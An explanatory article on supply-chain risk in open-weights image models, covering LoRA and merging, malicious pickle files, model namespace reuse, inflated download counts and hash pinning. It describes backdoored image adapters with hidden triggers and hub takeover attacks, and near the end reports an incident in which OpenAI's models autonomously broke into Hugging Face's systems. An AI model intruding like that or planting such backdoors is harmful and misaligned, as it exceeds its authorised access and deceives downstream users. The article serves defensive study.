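# Supply-Chain Risk in Open-Weights Image Models: Publisher Trust, Hash Pinning and Backdoors That Survive Fine-Tuning and Merging

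## How open image models are built, changed and shared

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Some companies run their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a good enough graphics card can then run these open-weights models at home, alter them and share the altered versions. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of eight sites where people share image models, describes the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 as the turning point.

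These sites are known as hubs. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, while Civitai is only for image generation. In a page on the two, Aarhus University compares Hugging Face to the code-sharing site GitHub and Civitai to DeviantArt, where people show their artwork. Few users of either hub know who made the parts of the model they run. Image models now have a supply chain, meaning that one product depends on components from many suppliers. Unusually, many of these suppliers are hobbyists using pseudonyms.

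### The parts of a model

Stable Diffusion and most of its successors have three parts that work in turn when someone asks for a picture. The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The denoiser starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, steered by those numbers. The image decoder expands the result into pixels. (A fourth part, the image encoder, compresses pictures for training and editing.) The denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, which the literature calls a latent, because this costs far less computing. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, a study of security on image-model hubs, give the step as

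$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise in it, $c$ is the output of the text encoder, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and the remaining symbols are constants from a fixed schedule. The prompt enters this formula only through $c$, so someone who alters the text encoder can change how the model responds to a given word without modifying the denoiser.

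The parts of an image model have changed over the years. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 replaced the U-Net, an older network design, with a transformer and went from one or two text encoders to three, according to the University of Virginia's *Image Generation Guide*. The guide lists 20 to 50 denoising steps as usual for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and one to four for sped-up versions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the FLUX models use flow matching, a related method that also turns noise into an image in stages.

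A user can replace each part separately. Civitai's members upload image decoders (listed as VAEs) separately from whole models and small add-ons, and some add-ons change the text encoder as well as the denoiser. So a single picture may depend on a denoiser from one publisher, a text encoder from another and a decoder from a third, and a defect in any of them can affect the picture.

### Three ways of changing one

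A checkpoint is a file or set of files containing a model's full weights. Full fine-tuning continues training a checkpoint on new pictures and may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the base weights fixed and trains a small set of changes to add to them. Merging computes a new checkpoint from the weights of existing ones without any training, in the simplest case by averaging them.

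LoRA needs a little more explanation because most shared image add-ons take this form. A network layer holds a matrix of weights $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The adapter supplies two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the layer then uses

$$W' = W + sBA$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the change. Users usually choose a value between 0 and 1, and LoRA pages on Civitai recommend one. Adapters are small because the rank $r$ is low. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 4 to 16 in typical adapters. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer has a million weights. With $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ have 8,000 numbers each, so the adapter stores 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the layer's total. The same paper counts 11 million parameters in an ordinary LoRA for Stable Diffusion v1.5, about 1.3% of the 860 million in the model it modifies.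 The files are usually 2 to 200 megabytes, so users can easily keep dozens of them.

The user can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it off at will. The user can also add $sBA$ to $W$ and save the sum as a new checkpoint. That checkpoint contains only $W'$, so a later user has no separate adapter to inspect or remove.

### How much people share, and which models

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models of all kinds, including language and speech models, in late October 2026. KDnuggets' *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now!* put the number of text-to-image models at over 90,000 in 2026. In its spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) gave figures of 13 million users and more than two million public models for 2025. It also noted that users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned models and adapters, where they once only downloaded models.

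Figures for Civitai are rougher. RunPod, which rents out the computers that Civitai's members use to train LoRAs, reported in a 2025 case study that members trained about 868,000 LoRAs a month and that the site generated 50 million images a month. RunPod has a service to sell, and its LoRA figure counts those trained, many of which may never have been published. PixAI (2026), a smaller platform for anime art, claims more than 1.6 million LoRAs in its own market and lets users combine several in one image.

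Hugging Face's download counts give the best indication of how widely open image models are used, since there is no single ranking. Copies of the counts from different months are on techfordev's *Text to Image* page and in xychen0335's collection *Diffusion*.

| Model | Downloads on the counter | Date of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL base 1.0 | 2.0 million | April 2026 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 1.5 million | April 2026 |
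| Z-Image-Turbo | 1.2 million, later 1.08 million | April and July 2026 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 604,000 | July 2026 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 43,100 | July 2026 |
| FLUX.3 klein (ComfyUI version) | 799,000 | October 2026 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1-Uncensored-Quantized | 2.18 million | October 2026 |

techfordev labels its numbers "all-time", which can hardly be right, since the figure for Z-Image-Turbo fell between April and July. They probably cover a recent period. The last row deserves a second look. Qwen-Image comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the account behind this version is called abenzerps, and its compressed, "uncensored" derivative had well over twice the downloads of the FLUX.3 file on the same page.

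Old image models stay in use because people have built so much on them. Xakep's *Прорыв или нет?* (2026), a Russian overview of open image models, explains that SDXL was for a long time the only capable model people could train on an ordinary home graphics card, and that the community made thousands of trained versions and tens of thousands of remixes. FLUX.1-dev followed prompts far better but tended to collapse under serious retraining. The overview also covers newer releases, including Qwen-Image, Z-Image, FLUX.2, Krea 2, Ideogram 4 and the anime model Anima.

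Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 models that their makers advertise for uses the hubs forbid or restrict, mostly sexual images and copyrighted characters. The sample is therefore skewed, but it shows in more detail how derivatives build on one another. It contained 22,806 LoRAs and 1,141 checkpoints. The most common base was Illustrious, a derivative of SDXL, with 7,917 models, followed by the early Stable Diffusion versions with 4,812 and Pony, another SDXL derivative, with 4,779. One checkpoint built on Illustrious had more than 19 million downloads. Anyone who runs it depends on the makers of SDXL, Illustrious and the checkpoint itself, and probably on others.

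### One model on its way through the chain

Suppose a hobbyist wants a model for watercolour landscapes and downloads a base model from its developer's page on Hugging Face. The hub has already scanned the uploaded files for malicious code. The account name also offers some assurance, but less than it seems to, because some hubs let a stranger register a name that its first owner has given up.

She then fine-tunes the model on a few hundred paintings, using her own computer or a rented one. Nobody reviews the paintings or the resulting weights. She looks at some sample images and likes them.

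Next she merges her checkpoint with two others from Civitai, which she chose for their preview pictures. The merging program requires the models' layers to have matching shapes and combines their weights arithmetically. It doesn't test how any of the three models responds to an unusual prompt. She then adds a LoRA that sharpens fine detail, saves the result as one file and uploads it to Civitai under a new name.

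Chen and colleagues describe two checks that hubs make when a model is uploaded. Automated scanners and human reviewers look at the preview images, and the platform may compare the file with popular models to catch plagiarism. Chen and colleagues found no tool on these platforms that examines the weights for malicious functions. The previews are a weak substitute because the uploader chooses them, and behaviour triggered by a secret word will not appear in an image generated without that word. Other users then choose the model based on its previews, title and download count, and some of them will merge it again.

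Real merges look much like this one. Noginowa published version 3 of the merge *GleamPalette ANIMA* on Civitai on 17 November 2026, and its page lists four parent checkpoints and several LoRAs, with links to each. The page also carries a "Verified" mark and a ten-character hash, a shortened digest that identifies the file but doesn't show how the model behaves. One parent, PrismPalette ANIMA v3, has a name from the same series. If it is also a merge, a reader has to open its page to find its parents, and do the same for any of those that are merges. Civitai's *SugarPalette ANIMA* (2026) page, from September, also lists four parents, two LoRAs and the merging software.

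This is good practice, but it is voluntary and many uploaders don't do it. Wang and colleagues traced 942 Hugging Face repositories that stored files for CivArchive, a site that keeps models available after other hubs have removed them. Of these repositories, 62% had no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, and another 18% had an empty one. Two of the repositories held an identical set of 9,982 files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* also found that users had moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. LoRAs are often no better described on their original hubs. *AutoLoRA* (2025), a paper on choosing adapters automatically, lists poor documentation as one of the main obstacles.

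### Code in the file, behaviour in the weights

A model from a stranger can do harm in two ways. The file may run a program on the computer that opens it, which can steal passwords or install other software. Or the file may be harmless to the computer, but the weights may produce pictures that the user did not ask for and would not want. Most scanning on hubs checks for malicious programs.

Loading a model file can run malicious code if the file uses pickle, the format in which Python programs have traditionally saved their data. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild an object. Some of these instructions can call any Python function, so opening the file runs whatever its author put there. heise online's *Hugging Face* report describes two models with malicious code that the hub's scanners had failed to flag; one scanner apparently did not recognise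 the file as a pickle. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, Zanki, of ReversingLabs, the security firm that found the models, explains that the scanner checked that a file was valid before searching it, whereas the loader executes each instruction as it reads it, before it reaches any damage further on. Malicious code near the start of a broken file could therefore run without being scanned.

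The Next Web (2026) reported that by May 2026 the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. "Suspicious" is a broad category, and the count is weak evidence of how many uploaders meant harm.

Most of the field has adopted safetensors as the remedy. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. Both of the Civitai merges above use this format, though many older repositories still contain pickles.

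This protection covers only the weight file. A model repository can also contain Python code, and in July 2026 Zafran Security described flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image models, that could let such code run without the user's consent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps, and an attacker could exploit the gap between them. Version 0.38.0, released in May, closed that gap, but in older versions an attacker's code could run even if the safetensors weights were clean.

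Attackers have also used file formats that don't run code. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a search of 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories by the security specialist Düzgün, who found five malicious ones with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had appended a Windows program to a language model's file and altered the model's chat instructions so that its answers began with a command to extract and start the program. The user still had to run that command. This method is poorly suited to image models because they output pictures rather than text.

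None of these measures protects against the second danger. Safetensors stores whatever weights it is given, and a sabotaged model's weights are ordinary numbers stored in the usual places. A code scanner will pass them because they contain no code.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Lyu and colleagues give a harmless example, an adapter that looks like an ordinary LoRA for drawing cars. It produces a car for the prompt "a car" but a cat for "a cool car". The trigger is "cool car" and the target is the cat. An attacker would make the target an advertisement or political propaganda instead, and a user who never typed the trigger would see nothing wrong.

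The term "trigger word" can mislead newcomers. On Civitai it means a harmless, publicly listed word that the maker of a LoRA tells people to put in the prompt to call up its style or character. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 77% of models had at least one trigger word, and those models had 11 on average. Many of the words had no evident connection with what the model draws. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) likewise found that the listed words vary greatly in how well they match the sample images. Because LoRAs normally respond to strange words in strange ways, such a response isn't by itself evidence of sabotage.

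The usual score for a backdoor is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered generations that show the target}}{\text{all triggered generations}}$$

If 998 out of 1,000 "cool car" prompts produced a cat, the ASR would be 99.8%, the rate Lyu and colleagues report for their method on Stable Diffusion v1.5. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can classify images, to check the outputs, and any cat counted as a success. Other papers plant one fixed target picture and count a success when the pixel distance between that picture and the output falls below a threshold. The same cat in a different pose would pass the first test but could easily fail the second. Two papers that both report 90% may therefore have found backdoors of quite different strength, and a fall in ASR after some treatment may mean that the target has vanished or only that it has become blurred.

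Researchers also want to know whether the model still does its normal work, and for this many use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They pass a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, an older image-recognition network, and compare the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ (the spread and correlation) of the features that come out:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

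A lower FID is better, and two sets of images with identical statistics score zero. But a good FID doesn't show that a model is safe. Lyu and colleagues tested two backdoored adapters with similar FIDs, 15.54 and 15.97, and found that the first had an ASR of 5.4% and the second 99.8%.

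## What a publisher's name and popularity establish

The hobbyist with the watercolour model chose her base model because she recognised the developer's name and saw that many people had downloaded it. How much she can infer from either fact depends on how the hub assigns names and counts downloads.

### What a model name points to

A model's full name on Hugging Face has the form Author/ModelName. Author is the account of a person or an organisation, and ModelName is a repository under that account, which is a folder of files with a history of every change to them. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a developer writes this name into the code, and a library then downloads the repository's latest version from Hugging Face unless the developer has requested an older one. Two downloads under the same name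 a month apart can therefore be different files, often because the publisher has updated the model.

The second half of a repository's name, the model name, establishes almost nothing. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a menu option that copies a repository into the user's own account almost instantly and keeps the model's name by default. Any user can have a repository called "stable-diffusion-v1-5", and several do. The first half, the account name, is better evidence because only one account can hold it at a time, although it can pass from one account to another.

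Account names on the hub change hands or disappear for ordinary reasons. In one thread on the hub's forum, MaxwellMeyer wanted to use the name of a personal account, PramaLLC, for an organisation, so a staff member renamed the personal account to free it. In another thread, *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, staff deleted accounts whose owners had chosen the wrong name and wanted to start over. One owner lost a Persian language model along with the organisation and had to upload it again. Nobody acted improperly, but a name that someone had noted down before these changes could now lead to a different account or to none.

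### How a stranger can take over a name

When a user deletes an account, anyone can then register its name. Saraf and Balassiano call this danger model namespace reuse and explain it with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images.

In the simpler case, DentalAI deletes its account. Programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry get a 404 "not found" error. An attacker registers the name DentalAI, creates a repository called toothfAIry and uploads other files to it. The programs start working again, but they load the attacker's model.

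In the other case, a second company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, transfers the models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep running and their developers have no reason to change the code. Then the attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry. A repository at the old address takes precedence over the redirect, so the programs begin fetching the attacker's files. This case is more dangerous because the programs never stop working, so their developers get no warning.

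GitHub is stricter about one kind of renamed repository. According to its *Renaming a repository*, the site doesn't redirect calls to a renamed "action", a piece of automation that other projects run. Those calls fail until somebody corrects the name, which is a nuisance for developers but alerts them to the problem.

Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face and puts a green check mark next to those that Google has verified as deployable. Several models with the mark were listed under author accounts that no longer existed on Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of these account names, recreated the model and added a program that would connect back to their own computers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated environment in which it ran. They did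 the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the customer's deployment, which gave them an initial entry point into that customer's systems. They removed the harmful content after each test.

Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, also offered models with reusable names, and a GitHub search found thousands of vulnerable open-source projects, some of them well known. The team used hidden programs because they demonstrate the problem clearly. They did not test altered image weights, but because the substitution works by name, it would deliver a sabotaged safetensors file just as well.

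The team's screenshot of the recreated model's page shows 0 likes. Someone who remembered the original might have found that odd, but an automated deployment fetches the files without anyone looking at the page.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment, which shortens the exposure but doesn't end it. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the team also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither account describes a change by either company. When the team published in September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed. Hugging Face's current rules are hard to determine from outside. The forum thread *How to change your username* includes staff replies from 2021 to 2024 about renaming organisations,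 but these don't establish how redirects work today.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers pin each model to a particular commit, which is one recorded state of the repository. They also suggest keeping a copy of important models in storage the developer controls, and searching code for model names that someone else could register. Such names appear in default settings, comments and example notebooks as well as in the main program.

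### The disappearance of Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models, as runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. A July 2024 copy of RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page shows 11,100 likes. Runway took the repository down on 29 August 2024, so the model is no longer available at its original address.

Runway described the model's removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it had not actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had earlier found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION, the index of online pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. One of them, David Thiel, wanted developers to withdraw the models that could still produce such material. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the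 University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway about the model only days before its removal.

Programs that fetched the model by name stopped working, and some users did not understand why. In 2025 a user named aki0327 took the error for a licensing problem and asked for access in the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user suggested a different repository "with the same content". As late as June 2026 the documentation of Xinference, a program for running models, still gave Runway's address in its entry *stable-diffusion-v1.5*. The hosting company DeepInfra still accepts the old name but, according to a notice on its *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, sends the requests to a different model, SDXL Turbo.

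The replacement that the forum user suggested belongs to an account called stable-diffusion-v1-5. A November 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page lists one member for this "community" and shows 2.36 million downloads and 886 likes for its version of the model. Most people who run it presumably chose it because it has the right model name and others recommended it.

Runway removed the repository, but nobody else can publish under the runwayml name while the account exists. If Runway deleted the account too, every program that still requests the old address would be open to the kind of attack made on DentalAI.

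Even the original account name showed only that Runway had uploaded the model, not whether it had the right to do so. In a thread titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee responded to a takedown request by flagging the repository for disputed rights, and explained that the hub didn't know what agreements, if any, existed between Runway and Stability AI, the other company with a claim to the model.

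### Checking that a re-upload is the same file

Comfy-Org, the organisation behind the image-generation program ComfyUI, keeps an archive copy of *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Its model card describes the main file as "hash-identical" to Runway's. The card alone doesn't prove this, and anyone can copy its text. Another account, ZXC172, has a repository, also titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, with the same card text.

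A user can test the claim with a digest from a source that predates the removal. One comes from patrickvonplaten, in *v1-5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors*, a copy that the hub labels as a duplicate of Runway's own repository. The same user's name is on the last commit to the original. The page gives this SHA-256 digest:

`6ce0161689b3853acaa03779ec93eafe75a02f4ced659bee03f50797806fa2fa`

Another user's settings file on Hugging Face contains the same 64 characters, with a timestamp of 26 December 2023, eight months before the removal. Anyone can edit a timestamp in a text file, so the file alone would be weak evidence, but it is more convincing because two apparently unconnected accounts have the same value.

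The user then downloads the re-upload, computes its digest on her own computer and compares all 64 characters. If they match, she has the file that patrickvonplaten copied from Runway, no matter who has uploaded it since. wyyadd's *sd-1.5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors* is a copy of somebody else's archive copy and still has the same digest. slot-sloop's *v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors* makes the check easy by listing the source repository, the exact commit, the digest and the command that computes it.

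The check covers one file. Runway's repository also had separate folders for the text encoder, the scheduler and the safety checker, and a user who loads those has to check their files too. The check does not work on converted files. Comfy-Org also offers a version in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. Its digest differs from the original's even though the two should produce nearly the same pictures. lucid-dl, who converted the model for another program, reports verifying "numerical parity" with the source, meaning that the numbers agreed. A user can either accept that report or convert the original again and compare the results.

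A match also shows nothing about the quality of the original. Here, it confirms that the user has the model that Thiel and others wanted withdrawn.

### What downloads and likes measure

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS soon uploaded a repository that copied the model's name and description. The Hacker News (2026) reported that within 18 hours the repository had about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes and was first on Hugging Face's trending list. Its instructions included running a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May, and Hugging Face disabled access to it. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a similar script, most of them named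 after well-known language models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

HiddenLayer believed that the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine. They average almost four downloads a second over 18 hours. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, each request for certain files adds one to the total. By default, the hub counts requests for config.json, a small settings file. A request counts even if it asks only for the file's details and not its contents, so the total can rise without anyone downloading the weights.

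Hugging Face counts downloads more strictly for datasets than for models, treating all requests from one internet address within five minutes as a single download (*Datasets Download Stats*). It notes that organisations on its most expensive plan can buy request logs and estimate how many separate users a model has, but the public sees only the total. Even without manipulation, a model's count can be far above its number of users, since a server that restarts every hour may add to the count each time.

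All-time download totals can even fall. Users posted examples in 2026 in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and nobody outside the company could tell whether a correction or a fault had caused the drops. So the fall in Z-Image-Turbo's count between April and July may have been a revision, and techfordev's "all-time" label may have been right.

Suppose, though, that a model's popularity is genuine. Many people have then run it, and they would probably have noticed if it crashed or drew badly. Whether they would have noticed a backdoor depends on how often they type the trigger by accident. If each prompt contains it with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that none of $N$ prompts sets it off is

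$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

A large following is some evidence against a crude backdoor with a common trigger, but almost none against one with a rare trigger. In 50 million prompts, a trigger that is an odd string turning up once in a billion prompts has about a 95% chance of never appearing. A trigger that is an ordinary phrase turning up once in 100,000 would appear in about 500 of them. Even then, users would have to recognise the picture as sabotage, and most would blame a strange result on the model's usual mistakes.

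The fake Privacy Filter repository shows that a malicious repository can rank high on the trending list. The account name would have been a better guide, because anyone who compared Open-OSS with openai, the account that published the real model, could have spotted the imitation. The case provides no evidence about backdoors in image models, since Privacy Filter works on text and the harm came from a script.

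### Verified marks, organisations and long records

"Verified" means different things on different platforms. Google's green mark on Vertex AI meant that a model could be deployed there, and it stayed on models whose authors had gone. Hugging Face puts the word beside individual commits, where it applies only to that change and doesn't show that anyone has examined the weights. In Hugging Face's *Commit History* for the Comfy-Org archive, it appears beside both the original uploads and later edits by Hugging Face staff. It also appears in wyyadd's copy of a copy.

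An organisation's name doesn't prove its identity either. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024), a security researcher who had used malicious models in authorised tests of companies' defences, thought such attacks were practical mainly because of how organisations work on Hugging Face. According to zabuqasem's *What enables malicious models?*, any user could create an organisation with any name and invite a company's engineers to join it. The invitations came from Hugging Face's own domain, which made them look official.

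If a hub checks who is behind an account before granting a badge, the badge ties the account to a real company on the day of the check. That would help a user who was unsure whether Open-OSS had anything to do with OpenAI. Following a link from the developer's website gives much the same assurance. Neither shows that the company still controls the account or that its model is free of backdoors.

On Civitai the publisher is often a pseudonym with some years of uploads, not a company that users can check. This record still has value because it takes time to build and its owner would lose it if users discovered a fraud. A stranger who re-registers a deleted name starts with no likes, as Saraf and Balassiano did. But someone who breaks into a live account gets its whole record, and zabuqasem reports the view that serious attackers would target popular repositories for this reason.

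A publisher's good record is also weaker evidence of safety for a merged image model, because an honest publisher may still have used a parent checkpoint with a backdoor in it. The reputation of Noginowa, who made the GleamPalette merge, is evidence only of care in choosing its parents.

### Trusting the hub

All of these checks depend on the hub to some extent. The hub controls which repository a name leads to, and it supplies both the file and the digest on the file's page. Even the two older records of the Stable Diffusion digest are on Hugging Face's servers.

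In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, in what Fortune (2026) called the first significant autonomous AI hack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host there), and reported that the company's software packages were clean. The company later found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and that no other public models or datasets were affected, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

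This is reassuring, but it comes from the company's own investigation. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no unauthorised software release is different from finding that the intruders could not have made one. Users who had saved a model's digest on their own computers before July could download the file again and check it against that digest themselves.

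## How hash pinning and signatures work, and what they leave unchecked

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The digest that identified Runway's Stable Diffusion v1.5 came from SHA-256, which Hugging Face and Civitai both use. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long and is usually written as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.

The same bytes always give the same digest, and even the smallest change gives a digest that looks unrelated. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba5f, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db322. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a user can treat files with matching digests as identical.

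Different digests show that two files differ, but not by how much or whether the difference matters. A file's digest changes whether a publisher corrects a typo in the model's notes or an attacker sabotages its denoiser.

### Pinning a file

Hash pinning means accepting a file only if its digest equals a value recorded earlier. The user gets the digest from a source she has reason to trust and saves it where the file's supplier can't change it, such as in her own project's settings. Whenever she downloads the file, her program computes its digest, compares all 64 characters with her record, and loads the model only if they match. The comparison has to come before the loading, because just opening a pickle file can run malicious code.

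Python's package installer, pip, already offers hash pinning for software. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends pip's hash-checking mode for downloading an open-source tool that verifies models, because a fake copy of that tool could approve any model.

A pin's protection depends on where the first digest came from. A digest copied from the same page as the file will reveal a damaged download or a later change, but if the page was fraudulent from the start, its digest will match the fraudulent file. An older or independent record can also reveal a substitution, as with the re-uploads of Runway's model. Often no such record exists, so the user has to accept the first download, compute its digest and compare later downloads with it. This is called trust on first use.

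An image model usually needs more than one pin. In an example in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, a download of SDXL base 1.0 contains eight safetensors files even without the FP16 versions.

### Branches, tags and commits

Hugging Face users can also pin a whole repository by its commit hash. The hub is a collection of git repositories, as Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains. Git, which records every version of a project, computes a 40-character hash for each commit from its files and the history before it.

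According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the download software fetches the newest version on the main branch by default. The user can instead specify a "revision", which may be a branch, a tag, a pull request or a commit. To specify a commit, the user must give the full hash, not the seven-character form that many programs display.

| What the user records | What it refers to | Can it lead to different content later? |
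|---|---|---|
| Branch, such as "main" | The newest commit in one line of work | Yes, after any upload |
| Tag, such as "v1.0" | A commit that the publisher has labelled | Yes, if the publisher moves the label |
| Commit hash | One state of the whole repository | No, but the commit may disappear |
| SHA-256 digest | The exact bytes of one file | No |

Publishers can move a tag to a different commit, though tags are easy to mistake for fixed versions because they look like version numbers. HfHub, an independent program for managing repositories on the hub, has functions to create and delete tags, so a publisher can delete "v1.0" and attach the same label to another commit. A reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the revision, which is what the caller asked for, from the commit hash, which identifies the exact, unchangeable commit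 that the request resolved to.

A user who forgot to pin can find out which commit she received. The software saves downloads in a folder named after the commit hash, so she can copy the hash from the file's path and request that commit from then on.

A commit hash covers the weights only indirectly. Git handles multi-gigabyte files badly, so the hub stores them separately, and the commit holds a small pointer containing the large file's SHA-256 digest. An older Hugging Face guide, *Downloading files*, gives SHA-256 identifiers for files in large-file storage and SHA-1 identifiers for small files in git itself. Researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

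The SHA-256 digest of an important file is worth recording along with the commit. A user who pins a commit asks the hub for a particular version and normally relies on the hub and the download software to deliver it. A digest lets her check the bytes on her own disk, even if the copy came from another site. The commit is more convenient for a repository with dozens of files, but it goes out of date more easily, since correcting a line in the model card creates a new commit even though the weights are the same.

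### Why a pin needs a kept copy

When Runway deleted its repository, a pinned hash would have stopped a program from loading a different file in the model's place. It couldn't have restored the model, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't contain its data.

Commits can disappear even if the repository survives. A reply in the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* explains that repositories are meant to keep their history, but it also describes an operation that squashes a branch's commits together. HfHub's documentation marks this operation as destructive. Anyone who pinned one of the earlier commits may then be unable to fetch it. Civitai's moderators can also make files unavailable by archiving a model, after which the site's API omits the file list and download link, according to Civitai's *Model versions*.

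So the user has to keep her own copy of any file she can't do without, somewhere her download script can't reach. If she has set Hugging Face's software to save into an ordinary folder, running it again without a pin will fetch the new version of any file that has changed. She should also recompute the copy's digest before using it, because disks fail and other people may be able to write to the folder.

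### Short model hashes

Most users of image models see a much shorter version of the hash. Image-generation programs show a few characters so that people can tell which checkpoint made a picture. The ten-character hash on the GleamPalette merge's page is one example.

The best-known short hash comes from the web interface by the developer AUTOMATIC1111. The original version skipped the first 1,048,576 bytes of the file, applied SHA-256 to the next 65,536 and kept eight characters of the result. For WAI-illustrious-SDXL v16.0, a checkpoint of about 6.9 gigabytes that Civitai's documentation uses as an example, this method would read about one byte in 106,000. Someone could replace nearly all of the weights without changing the hash, and two legitimate fine-tunes would share a hash if those 65,536 bytes matched.

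AUTOMATIC's later commit, *change hash to sha256*, rewrote the function to read the entire file. The program now stores the full digest and keeps the short hash as a separate field. To save time, it reuses a stored digest unless the file's modification date is newer than the date stored with the digest. This is reasonable for labelling pictures, but a security check should recompute the digest.

Civitai still lists the older eight-character type, as AutoV1. AutoV2 is the first ten characters of the file's SHA-256 digest. For the WAI checkpoint, the digest begins A5F58EB1C33616 and AutoV2 is A5F58EB1C3. The 12-character AutoV3 for the same checkpoint is 22D8CB95B807, so it isn't a longer prefix of that digest. Users can search Civitai for an unidentified file by any of these hashes, but searches for many files at once require the full 64-character digest.

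Short hashes sometimes match by accident. Among $n$ files there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and two unrelated files have the same $b$-bit hash with probability $1/2^b$, so the expected number of matching pairs is

$$E = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2^b}$$

With 100,000 files there are about 5 billion pairs. Each hash character represents 4 bits, so eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible values. That gives an expected 1.2 matching pairs and about a 69% chance of at least one. With ten characters, or 40 bits, the expected number falls to about 0.005. But Hugging Face now has 3.19 million models. If each had one file, the expected number of accidental matches with ten-character hashes would be between four and five. With the full 256 bits, it would be about $4 \times 10^{-65}$, which is effectively zero.

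These figures assume that every hash behaves like a random number. The old AUTOMATIC1111 hash would collide more often, since related models can have identical bytes in the part of the file it covers.

Deliberate matches are a bigger problem than accidental ones. An attacker can keep changing an unimportant part of a file until its short hash matches the one he wants. Matching ten characters would take about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, which is feasible with ordinary graphics cards, whereas matching the full 256-bit hash would take about $2^{256}$, which is infeasible. A short hash therefore can't prove that a file is genuine, though it is a good label for finding a model's page or recording how someone made a picture.

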